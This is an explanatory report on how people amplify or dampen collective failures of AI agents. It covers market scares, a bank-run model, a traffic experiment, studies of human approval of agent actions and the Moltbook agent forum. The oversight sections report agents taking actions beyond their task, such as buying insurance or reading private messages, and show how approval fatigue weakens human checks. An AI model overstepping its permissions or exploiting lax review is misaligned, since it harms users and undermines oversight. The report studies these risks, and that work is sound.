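# Human participation as an amplifier of collective AI failures

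## What does it mean for people to amplify a collective AI failure?

Companies and individuals increasingly let AI systems trade shares, move money and choose routes for them. When many of these systems respond to the same information in the same way, they can together cause harm that none of them would have caused alone. Researchers often study this danger in simulations where every participant is an AI system. In practice, these systems act among people, who may notice an error and stop it. But people may also believe the error, pass it on and act on it themselves, making the damage larger than the AI systems would have caused without them.

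An early, simple example dates from September 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United it fell*, it began when someone looking up airline cancellation policies late one night came across an old story about United Airlines filing for bankruptcy. The story was from 2002, but the copy on a Florida newspaper's website did not carry that date. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that it rose to the top of the site's list of popular stories and appeared on Google News. According to The Register's *Google News farce triggers Wall Street sell-off* (2008), Google insisted that the paper had republished the piece, while the paper's owner replied that Google's software must have pulled it from the archive. The Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* describes how a reporter for a newsletter that supplied Bloomberg then ran his usual search for "bankruptcy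 2008", found the story with a recent date on the page, and posted it to Bloomberg's terminals.

*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reports that shares of United's parent company fell by as much as 76% within minutes before Nasdaq halted trading. Shares of four other airlines were down between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest point that day, according to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the New York Federal Reserve. Google's program had only listed an old article, and the losses came after a reporter, and then investors, mistook it for current news.

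### The terms

Here, an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions for someone. Most current agents rest on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Google's indexing software of 2008 and most of the trading programs in older market scares fall well short of this. They still serve as precedents because numbers and mutual dependence matter more here than intelligence. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, points out that even simple programs can produce undesirable outcomes once they are numerous and depend on one another.

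A collective failure is a harm that many decisions cause together but none would cause alone. For example, a bank may close if ten thousand depositors empty their accounts on the same morning, though no single withdrawal would damage it and each depositor may have acted sensibly. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), an experiment with populations of agents that share a limited capacity, found that grouping into "tribes" benefited individual agents under exactly the conditions in which the population as a whole did worst. Every agent in a population can therefore pass a test given to one agent at a time, and the population can still fail.

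Researchers are therefore interested in agent-only simulations, in which every participant is an AI agent. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues for them as a branch of sociology, because controlled experiments and complete logs let researchers trace how roles, incentives and the structure of contact among agents lead to coordination or conflict. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, accept such studies as a source of mechanisms and hypotheses, but argue that only direct investigation can show whether the same dynamics occur when people take part.

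A mixed population is a group in which people and agents act in the same environment and affect one another. Its behaviour can't be inferred from studying the people and the agents separately, and Tsvetkova and colleagues give three reasons: machines behave differently from people, people treat machines differently from how they treat one another, and the presence of machines, or even a suspicion of it, can change how people treat other people. The review mentions a cryptocurrency marketplace where traders herded after a bot made a purchase, increasing the volume of buying, an effect that a study of the bot alone would have missed.

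### Larger than what?

People amplify a collective AI failure when they make it larger or more likely, and dampen it when they make it smaller or less likely. Both claims compare a situation that includes people with one that doesn't, so they are meaningful only if the situation without people is specified. There are two quite different ways to take people out.

An addition comparison looks at the same agents with and without people around them, which isolates what the people's reactions contribute. A replacement comparison keeps the group the same size but puts people in the places of some agents, which shows whether a person in that position does more or less harm than an agent would. A regulator who wants to know how far the public might spread an error made by trading agents needs the addition comparison. A bank deciding whether to hand a trading desk over to agents needs the replacement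 comparison, because either people or agents will run the desk.

We can't tell from either comparison whether the agents made any difference. That requires a third baseline, a group of people alone, because people can start a scare of this kind without AI agents. In April 2025, a false report that the White House would pause most of its new tariffs caused an 8% swing in share prices in about half an hour. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traced the headline to what was apparently one person's misreading of an official's remark. An account on X boosted it, CNBC's analysts discussed it on air, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. NPR (2025) put the market movement at $2.4 trillion within ten minutes. Trading programs must also have been active that morning, so this is not a pure example of people acting alone. But the false report began with a person and spread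 through newsrooms, so it would be rash to attribute all of a similar swing to AI agents just because the market was full of them.

Few studies have all the baselines, but *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a traffic experiment with all-agent, all-human and mixed groups. Collective costs in the mixed groups stayed below those of the all-agent reference, so replacing agents with people dampened the failure. Yet the imbalance between the roads grew with the share of agents, so comparing the same mixed groups with the all-human groups would show that adding agents made traffic worse.

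Whether mixing people and AI helps or hurts can also depend on the measure of success, even within one set of results. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), agents that worked alongside people did better than agents working only with each other (a standardised difference of 0.618, which researchers usually consider medium-sized), while the people's own performance changed little. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which, on average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

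Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, place mixed groups on a scale between all-human and all-agent groups. They write that people in a network of agents can either "rescue or compound" its failures. To find out which, they propose swapping a person for an agent at one fixed position, or varying the share of agents, and comparing the results with matched all-human and all-agent groups. Both designs replace one kind of member with the other. The effect of adding people is harder to isolate because it also makes the group bigger, and size affects how a group behaves whoever its members are.

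### An illustrative bank

A bank run, in which each depositor withdraws partly because they expect others to, illustrates the difference between the comparisons. In a hypothetical example, a bank can meet withdrawals of up to 25% of its deposits, and AI agents control 15% of the deposits on behalf of their owners. A false signal that the bank is in trouble leads every agent to withdraw. The bank pays out 15% and survives.

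People hold the other 85% of deposits. Suppose they see the money leaving and withdraw 30% of their own. That is 25.5% of all deposits (0.85 × 0.30), which brings total withdrawals to 40.5%, and the bank fails.

| Who holds the deposits and what they do | Share withdrawn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents withdraw their 15%; the other 85% stays put | 15% | Bank survives |
| Agents withdraw their 15%; people withdraw 30% of the other 85% | 40.5% | Bank fails |
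| Agents hold every deposit and withdraw it all | 100% | Bank fails |
| People hold every deposit and ignore the false signal | 0% | Bank survives |
| People hold every deposit, believe the signal and withdraw 30% | 30% | Bank fails |

On the addition comparison, people amplified the failure because their reaction pushed withdrawals past what the bank could withstand. On the replacement comparison, they dampened it, since agents controlling every deposit would have withdrawn 100%, while the mixed population withdrew 40.5%.

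That dampening concerns only the amount of money that leaves the bank, which closes in both cases. A claim about amplification therefore has to specify a measure as well as a baseline, because the answer can differ depending on whether we measure the amount that leaves or the bank's survival.

People can cause the bank to close by withdrawing much less than 30% of their money. If agents hold a share *a* of the deposits and withdraw all of it, and people withdraw a fraction *h* of the rest, the total outflow is *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. With *a* at 15%, the outflow passes 25% once *h* exceeds about 11.8%. So withdrawing roughly one dollar in eight of the people's money is enough to close a bank that the agents could not close by themselves.

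In the first row of the table, the bank survives because people own 85% of its deposits and leave them there. If the bank held only the agents' deposits, with enough cash to cover a quarter of them, the agents would break it without help. The people who do the damage when they react therefore also protect the bank when they don't, so an addition comparison has to state whether "without people" means that their money is absent or merely idle.

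The last two rows give the people-alone baseline, which affects how much of the run can be attributed to the agents. If people would have ignored the signal, the agents triggered the entire run. If people would have believed it and withdrawn 30% anyway, the bank would have failed without the agents, which raised the outflow from 30% to 40.5%.

We would need evidence from real and simulated runs to estimate how much money real depositors would move after such a signal. The agents' share is also a guess, though perhaps not a wild one. Neil McDonald, who heads the US business of the trading platform Moomoo, estimates in the Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute about 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of 2026. His estimate is for trades, not deposits, and his company offers the service.

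### The parts people play

Depositors are only one kind of participant. People can enter a collective failure in at least six roles:

- A relay passes on what agents produce, as the newsletter reporter did with the old United story.
- A follower of advice does what an AI system recommends, perhaps at the same moment as thousands of others who asked a similar system.
- A depositor or trader moves money after seeing what others do, or after guessing what they are about to do.
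- An exploiter works out how agents behave and takes advantage of it.
- An operator sets agents up, instructs them and decides how much risk they may take.
- An overseer watches what agents do and has the power to correct or stop them.

One person can hold several of these roles, and none of them is inherently harmful or protective. An operator, for example, can push an agent to take more risk, though people usually picture the operator as the one restraining it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania who built a trading agent on the language model Claude and gave it $100,000 of pretend money. The agent kept drifting towards large, steady companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to push it into riskier trades. One practice account proves nothing about markets, but it does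 suggest that agents simulated on their default settings may be more cautious than the agents people actually use.

### Who is amplifying whom?

In the bank example, the agents acted first and people enlarged the result. Agents can also enlarge a failure that began elsewhere. Tsvetkova and colleagues give the example of the 2010 US "flash crash", a sudden plunge in share prices that largely reversed within the hour. In their reading, high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by amplifying the price swings. Their review also gives an example from Twitter of an effect that runs from machines to people. Bots linked equally to true and false stories from low-credibility sites, but people preferred the false ones, and this preference spread falsehood further.

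The right remedy depends on whether machines or people are doing the amplifying. Rules that slow trading programs down, for instance by processing orders in batches, target amplification by machines but would do little about depositors who panic at a headline.

Yet it is often impossible to tell the direction from events, even when every trade has a time stamp. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The main US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes, and KQED (2013) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value before a denial brought prices back. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* repeats the popular explanation that news-reading programs traded on the message as if it were true. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, doubted it. He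 told Fortune (2013) that the first high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, though their programs normally respond within milliseconds, and he thought that people had made the first trades. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* suggests another possibility: people may have held back from buying for a second, which would leave no trade in the record, and programs may have sold in response to the lack of buyers.

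Better records would not fully solve the problem, because in a loop each side reacts to the other. Suppose, again only for illustration, that agents sell $10 million of shares on a false report. People respond to any selling by agents by selling half as much themselves, and agents respond to people's selling in the same proportion. The sales, in millions of dollars, run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and add up to 20. Without people's reactions the total would have been 10, so people seem to account for all of the extra 10. But if the agents had ignored people's selling, the total would have been 15, so the agents' reactions account for 5 of that same 10. The two contributions add up to 15, more than the extra 10, because every sale after the second round depended on both people and agents reacting.

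A real market event happens only once, with people and algorithms reacting to each other. *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off* (Goldman and Towfighi, 2026) found no obvious catalyst for the 10% fall in South Korea's Kospi index on one day in June 2026. It described traders and trading algorithms selling together, with the algorithms often the more consequential of the two. This account is plausible, but nobody can rerun the day without the algorithms to check it. An experimenter can stop one side from reacting, for example by showing people a recording of the agents' trades, so that people can react to the agents but the agents can't react to them.

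## Why are people expected to make collective failures smaller?

People are expected to have a steadying influence because they differ from a crowd of similar agents. People disagree more, so a false signal that moves every agent may move only some people. They react more slowly, which leaves time for someone to correct a mistake before it spreads. They can also refuse an agent permission to act, or switch it off.

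People don't have to be wiser than agents to make collective failures smaller. If half of a bank's depositors believe a false rumour and the other half happen not to, the bank may survive even though nobody knew the truth.

### Differences among people

According to Yasseri and colleagues, research on collective intelligence has linked diversity, among other conditions, to how well groups perform. The traffic experiment by Ezaki and colleagues tests this idea directly, because its drivers do well only if they make different choices. Two identical roads lead from a suburb to a business district, and each driver picks one every morning without seeing what the others pick. If *n* of *N* drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. A nearly empty road therefore takes about 20 minutes, a road with half the drivers 60, and a road with all of them 100.

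The group's average travel time depends only on how evenly the drivers split between the two roads. If a share *p* takes one road, weighting each road's time by its share of drivers gives *p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)), which simplifies to 60 + 160(*p* − ½)². An even split averages 60 minutes. Twenty drivers who each tossed a coin would average 62 minutes, so the group does well when its drivers choose differently from one another, and skill can improve the result only slightly.

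The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each chose a road based on the rules, its own last five trips and the day's traffic message, and could not talk to the others. Groups of 50 agents averaged 64 minutes when the message only named the road that had been less crowded the day before. The average rose to 95 minutes when the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and most said they expected others to switch or cause congestion.

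This was a poor choice for each agent as well as for the group. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would have taken 26.4 minutes. Hardly any switched, and the jam was still there when the researchers stopped at round 100.

Six groups of 20 people received the same warning and averaged about 62 minutes, while groups of 20 agents averaged about 96. The people did better without agreeing on a good strategy. On average they took the recommended road 51% of the time, but some took it almost always and others almost never, and individuals largely kept to their habits throughout the session. By contrast, 98 of 100 agents took it less than 10% of the time.

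The researchers then mixed the two, in 24 rooms of 20 drivers each, eight rooms for each number of agents. Everyone received the warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Room average (minutes) | People's average | Agents' average | How often people took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 62 | about 62 | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
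| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |
| 20 | about 96 | – | about 96 | – |

People came to use the road that the agents avoided, apparently by trial and error. In the rooms with 15 agents, they took it 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% of the time in the last ten rounds. Across the mixed rooms, people changed roads after 73% of slow trips but only 22% of fast ones. But when agents played among themselves under the warning, they stayed on the same road after nearly every slow trip, and the few that had a fast trip went straight back to the jammed road. People adjusted without knowing much about the agents. They knew that some players were AI, but not how many, and their average guess was 63% in rooms where agents made up 25% of the drivers.

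The travel-time formula gives a rough estimate of how much time this adjustment saved. If people had kept following the tip about half the time, as they did when no agents were present, the rooms with 15 agents would have averaged about 80 minutes. Replacing five agents with five people would then have saved around 16 minutes simply because people were split between the roads. Their adjustment saved another nine minutes, which brought the average close to 70, the best possible with 15 agents on one road.

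Every room had 20 drivers, so people replaced agents instead of joining them. This replacement comparison overstates how much the people helped the agents that remained. Suppose the roads had a fixed capacity, with a trip taking 20 + 4*n* minutes however many drivers there were, which is the same formula for 20 drivers. Fifteen agents alone on one road would need 80 minutes each. If five people joined them and took the other road, the people would need 40 minutes and the agents would still need 80. In this addition comparison, the average falls only because the newcomers have quick trips.

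Results in the real rooms were close to this sketch. With 15 agents present, people's trips were 16.5 minutes shorter than under an even split, and the agents' trips were about 20 minutes longer. If an agent travels or books on someone's behalf, that person presumably bears the delay, although Ezaki and colleagues note that they measured losses to players in a game, not to real clients.

Disagreement can also come from sources other than people. When the researchers sent the warning to just 5 of 20 agents and gave the rest the previous day's travel times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agents were warned and 95 when all of them were. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit by varying what agents see. Disagreement among people is also not guaranteed, because those who rely on the same models for advice may start to make similar choices.

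The experiment has weaknesses that make the mixed-room results less certain. The researchers filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so the number of agents in a room was correlated with when its participants arrived. They completed six rooms after seeing earlier results. In all eight sets of three rooms, the split between the roads was more uneven with 15 agents than with 5. If the sets were independent, the probability of getting such a consistent result by chance would be 1 in 256. But some sets shared recruitment periods, and when the researchers grouped those sets, the probability rose to 1 in 16 or 1 in 4, depending on the grouping. Those were the lowest values the grouped tests could produce.

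The all-human and all-agent figures come from separate sessions under different conditions. People earned a bonus for shorter trips. Only the agents were instructed to think about how other drivers might react, which may explain some of their second-guessing.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In groups of 50, the warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though both were already well above 60 minutes without it. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91.5 minutes when it answered without reasoning, and 70.0 or 74.7 minutes when it reasoned first, depending on the amount of reasoning requested. People who replaced agents like these would have much less to improve. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, jammed one road even when it received the tip without the warning, and averaged 92.4 minutes.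 The mixed rooms used only GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other agents.

### Slow reactions

A cascade grows because each reaction prompts more reactions. Slowing the participants does not by itself make the cascade smaller, though it seems natural to expect that it would. In the earlier example, where each round of selling was half the size of the last, an initial $10 million of selling would grow to a total of $20 million whether a round took a second or a day.

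Delay reduces the total only if something stops the cascade in the meantime. Suppose instead that each round is one and a half times as large as the one before, and that a correction ends the selling after ten minutes. If each reaction takes one minute, ten rounds occur before the correction and sales total about $1.1 billion. If each takes five minutes, only two rounds occur and sales total $25 million. Without a correction, the slower cascade would grow just as large as the fast one but take five times as long. Slower reactions help with errors like the false report of explosions at the White House in 2013, which was soon denied. Investors who had not reacted by then no longer had a reason to sell.

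When the signal persists, a delay only postpones the response. The agents in the traffic game received the warning every morning, so a driver who took a week to think about it would still have faced the same warning. Similarly, a depositor who leaves money in a troubled bank out of habit may still withdraw it next month if the doubts remain. The delay helps only if the bank uses the time, for instance to borrow cash or publish accounts that settle the question.

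Slowness can also help by spreading reactions out. Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents with no traffic message, and almost every agent changed roads every morning. In one run, 48 agents ended up on the same road, and nearly all the agents then kept switching together, so the roads never balanced. If only half of those 48 had reacted the next morning, 24 would have moved and the split would have been 24 to 26. But if all 48 had waited a day and then moved together, the same jam would have formed on the other road a day later. Slowness helps here because people are slow to different degrees, so this is another benefit of diversity.

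People who are slow to join a cascade may also be slow to stop it. Green (2021) makes this point in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* about laws that let people request human review of an automated decision after it has been made. The person affected has to know about the right and use it, and the remedy can come too late to prevent the harm. Supervision is more promising when a person decides before an agent acts.

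### Approving and stopping agents

Supervision can prevent a collective failure without catching every error. In the hypothetical bank that can pay out 25% of its deposits, suppose that agents control 40% and all try to withdraw on a false signal, while everyone else stays put. The bank closes. If each agent instead needs its owner's approval, and owners refuse to withdraw 45% of the agent-controlled money, the outflow falls to 22% of deposits and the bank survives. More than half of the bad withdrawals still go through, so approval would be a poor safeguard for any single account, but it stops enough of them to keep the total below the threshold.

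This assumes that owners refuse the right requests, but people don't reliably judge AI output well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. As mentioned earlier, human-AI combinations did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

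In one of these experiments, for example, people classified bird images correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73% but people scored 55%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to distrust the AI. If so, human supervision will be least useful where agents are better at the task than the people supervising them.

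More recent AI does not seem to have changed this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers, so the exact numbers are provisional.

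In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an owner does when approving an agent's request. But the experiments measured performance on a task. They did not measure whether reviewers prevent some of the errors when thousands of agents make the same mistake at once, which people could do even if they slightly lowered average accuracy.

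Green is more pessimistic about supervision in practice. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes override them wrongly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, while judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Green also cites some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors.

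His second objection is that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security, which encourages governments to adopt flawed algorithms and lets vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. The same could happen with agents. If a bank lets far more agents move money because their owners must approve each transfer, and the owners check poorly, the bank could be more exposed than if it had allowed fewer agents with no check.

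Someone approving an agent's action often has less information than these officials had, since the request may describe only the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. People approved 55.0% of these bad requests when shown a conventional prompt, 32.5% when shown a full log of what the agent had done, and 24.2% when shown a summary of what the action would bring about. The 45% refusal rate in the bank example comes from the result for the conventional prompt.

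Better information slowed decisions, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt to 38.6 with the log and 33.2 with the summary. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 8.3% with the conventional prompt to 14.2% with the summary. The study was exploratory, and the summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance.

Letting people set rules in advance may not save their attention for the decisions that need it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set rules for whether the agent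 could always take certain kinds of action, had to ask, or could never take them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

These people saw fewer prompts than those who decided on everything (10.9 on average, against 18), so the number of prompts does not explain their leniency. But Yan notes that the comparison is imperfect, because the rules determined which actions people saw. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information had no chance to refuse a request for it. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, and ran the study without review by an ethics board. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since 88.2% of those who decided on every action were happy for the agent to call the airport unasked to confirm a flight.

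Approval rates from a simulated day can't predict a bank run, but they show how narrowly a bank could fail. If owners approved 66.8% of the withdrawals from the hypothetical bank, it would lose 26.7% of its deposits and close.

Both experiments involved fewer than 20 decisions per person, far below what heavy users of agents face. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn on a mode that allows everything rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study, and 80 of those 105 involved automatic approval, though such reports don't show how often automatic approval ends well. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The sample is small, but the answers fit the warning in *Let the Agent Do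 It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence of supervision.

A collective failure would make the problem worse, since many agents would ask for permission at about the same time, when their owners may be busy and alarmed. One response is to let a model handle routine approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that the coding tool Claude Code introduced an automatic mode partly to reduce approval fatigue. But people are useful reviewers because they may disagree with the agents, and some of that disagreement is lost when the reviewer is a model that may share the agents' errors. People can also approve an action despite a correct warning. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven excessive ones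 to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

Even an attentive owner may see nothing wrong with an action that contributes to a collective failure. An agent in the traffic game could explain that it was avoiding the recommended road because others would rush to it. That sounds sensible. Among people who played under the same warning in groups without agents, 47 of the 119 who answered a questionnaire afterwards said they usually avoided the road for this reason. An owner who thought the same way would approve the agent's choice. Only someone who can see how many drivers are on each road can spot the error.

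A traffic authority, a stock exchange or a bank regulator can have that view and change the conditions for everyone at once. Ezaki and colleagues showed what such a change might achieve by replacing the warning with the previous day's travel times in round 31 of five runs. The average trip fell from 92 minutes before the change to between 67 and 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50. But on the first morning, almost every agent moved to the empty road, and the group spent 94 to 100 minutes in a new jam.

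## How do people spread what agents produce?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that admitted only AI agents as members, opened in late January 2026. People were supposed only to watch. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. People shared these posts well beyond the forum, and traders bought tokens that used its name. However, it is unclear how much of the shared material agents had produced.

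### How an agent comes to post

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks from its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an owner connected an agent to the forum by installing a text file of instructions. A scheduler called the "heartbeat" then activated the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

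Owners influence their agents even when they don't intervene. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 agents to their owners' Twitter accounts and found that agents wrote more like their own owners than like randomly chosen users. This held even for agents with no public description, which suggests that agents also pick up their owners' habits through everyday use.

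A post on Moltbook could come from an agent that had run for days without human input, from one whose owner had just told it what to write, or from anything in between. It could also come directly from a person, because a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent.

### Telling agents from people by their timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate autonomous accounts from human-prompted ones. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any time.

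Li collected 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks. For each account with at least five posts, Li measured the gaps between consecutive posts, dropped gaps of under a second as duplicates, and divided the standard deviation of the remaining gaps by their average. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is higher when the gaps are more uneven. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 8 hours give about 0.35, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours have the same average but give about 1.39. Li left out comments because agents can reply as soon as someone mentions them, whatever their schedule.

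| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention outside the forum, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. Posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range, but such content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents, so Li attributed that theme to people as well. Talk of "my human" followed a phrase in Moltbook's instructions,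 and the evidence on "secret languages" was mixed.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first posters. Since about 15% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The search also found the first use of a keyword, which may not have been the post that people shared. The earliest "consciousness" post, for example, was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

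### How far can we trust the timing?

Human prompting is only one cause of irregular posting. An agent may also wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its coefficient tends towards √(1 − *p*), which is 0.71 for an agent that posts half the time and 0.95 for one that posts a tenth of the time. Li's method would usually classify these agents as unclear, even though nobody had prompted them.

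The shutdown creates a bigger problem, because the gap it left could make an agent that posts on a regular schedule look human-influenced. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after researchers found the security flaw, and returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, though the times given in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. If an agent posted every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with 72 hours in between, its coefficient would be about 2.0, well inside the human-influenced range. Li describes removing very short gaps but does not mention removing this long one.

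Li's results for shorter periods suggest that the long gap matters. The autonomous share was 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% in the following days, far above the 15.3% for the full two weeks. But it was only 9.2% around the peak before the shutdown, so the gap can't explain all of the variation. Li's explanation is that accounts look less regular the longer one watches them. Either way, the headline figures depend heavily on the dates chosen.

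Li also checked whether accounts with irregular timing looked more human in other respects, such as using promotional language or belonging to owners with certain kinds of Twitter account. Both were almost unrelated to timing, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That may be true, but it would mean that content and ownership don't support the timing measure, and Li had no accounts whose real authors were known to test it against.

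The main evidence is therefore the shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall in that analysis. But the site had reset every agent's credentials, so a person had to reconnect each account by hand. The first accounts to return would likely be those with attentive owners, whether or not those owners had been prompting posts. Any account that had also posted before the shutdown would have a long gap in its record, which would make it look irregular, so the test partly produces the result it is meant to check. Li also writes in one place that human-run accounts returned first and in another that scheduled agents did.

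A later study by Zerhoudi and colleagues gives more reason for caution because it shows that software working in bursts can look very irregular. It classed 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running in March as irregular, including one that had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person. The study doesn't directly refute Li, because it counted comments as well as posts and set a lower threshold for irregularity than Li did. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, examined three Moltbook agents individually and argues that their machine signatures rule out a person controlling them like puppets, though three cases can't show how common such agents were.

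*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's measure for a more modest purpose. It treats regular timing as "automation-consistent behavior", which seems safer than Li's use.

The 54.8% figure is the share of frequent posters with very uneven timing. As a measure of human influence, it could be too high if some of those accounts were automated, or too low if some people prompted their agents on a schedule.

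### From post to screenshot to price

The evidence about some individual posts is more direct. The Daily Dot reported that one X user published screenshots showing that they had told their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". According to Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It*, Peter Girnus claimed to have spent 20 minutes writing a manifesto about a platform that humans could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had shared the manifesto as a remarkable development. Girnus's claim is the only evidence that he wrote it, but Karpathy's followers had no more reason to think that an agent did.

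Most people saw Moltbook through screenshots on X, which showed posts without their threads and made them hard to check. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found that many of the most popular screenshots were fake. In one, an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Several others, about agents that wanted to talk privately, seemed to be advertising commercial services. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, traced some viral screenshots to marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that had never existed on the forum. Even a complete record of the agents' behaviour would not include those invented posts.

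Well-known people then gave the story a wider audience. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity" (the singularity is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence). News coverage added excitement and doubt. Fortune (2026) warned that posts were hard to trace to their source, and quoted Stewart's view that humans had probably written some of the content.

By 30 January, *A Reddit-like social network for AI agents is getting weird* (2026) had reported that MOLT, a token with no connection to the site, had risen by more than 7,000%. TokenPost described a second token, MOLTBOOK, which drew attention after the forum's X account appeared to interact with it and claim fees. The percentage rise doesn't show how much money changed hands or whether buyers believed the agents were conscious, since a trader could have bought simply because they expected others to buy.

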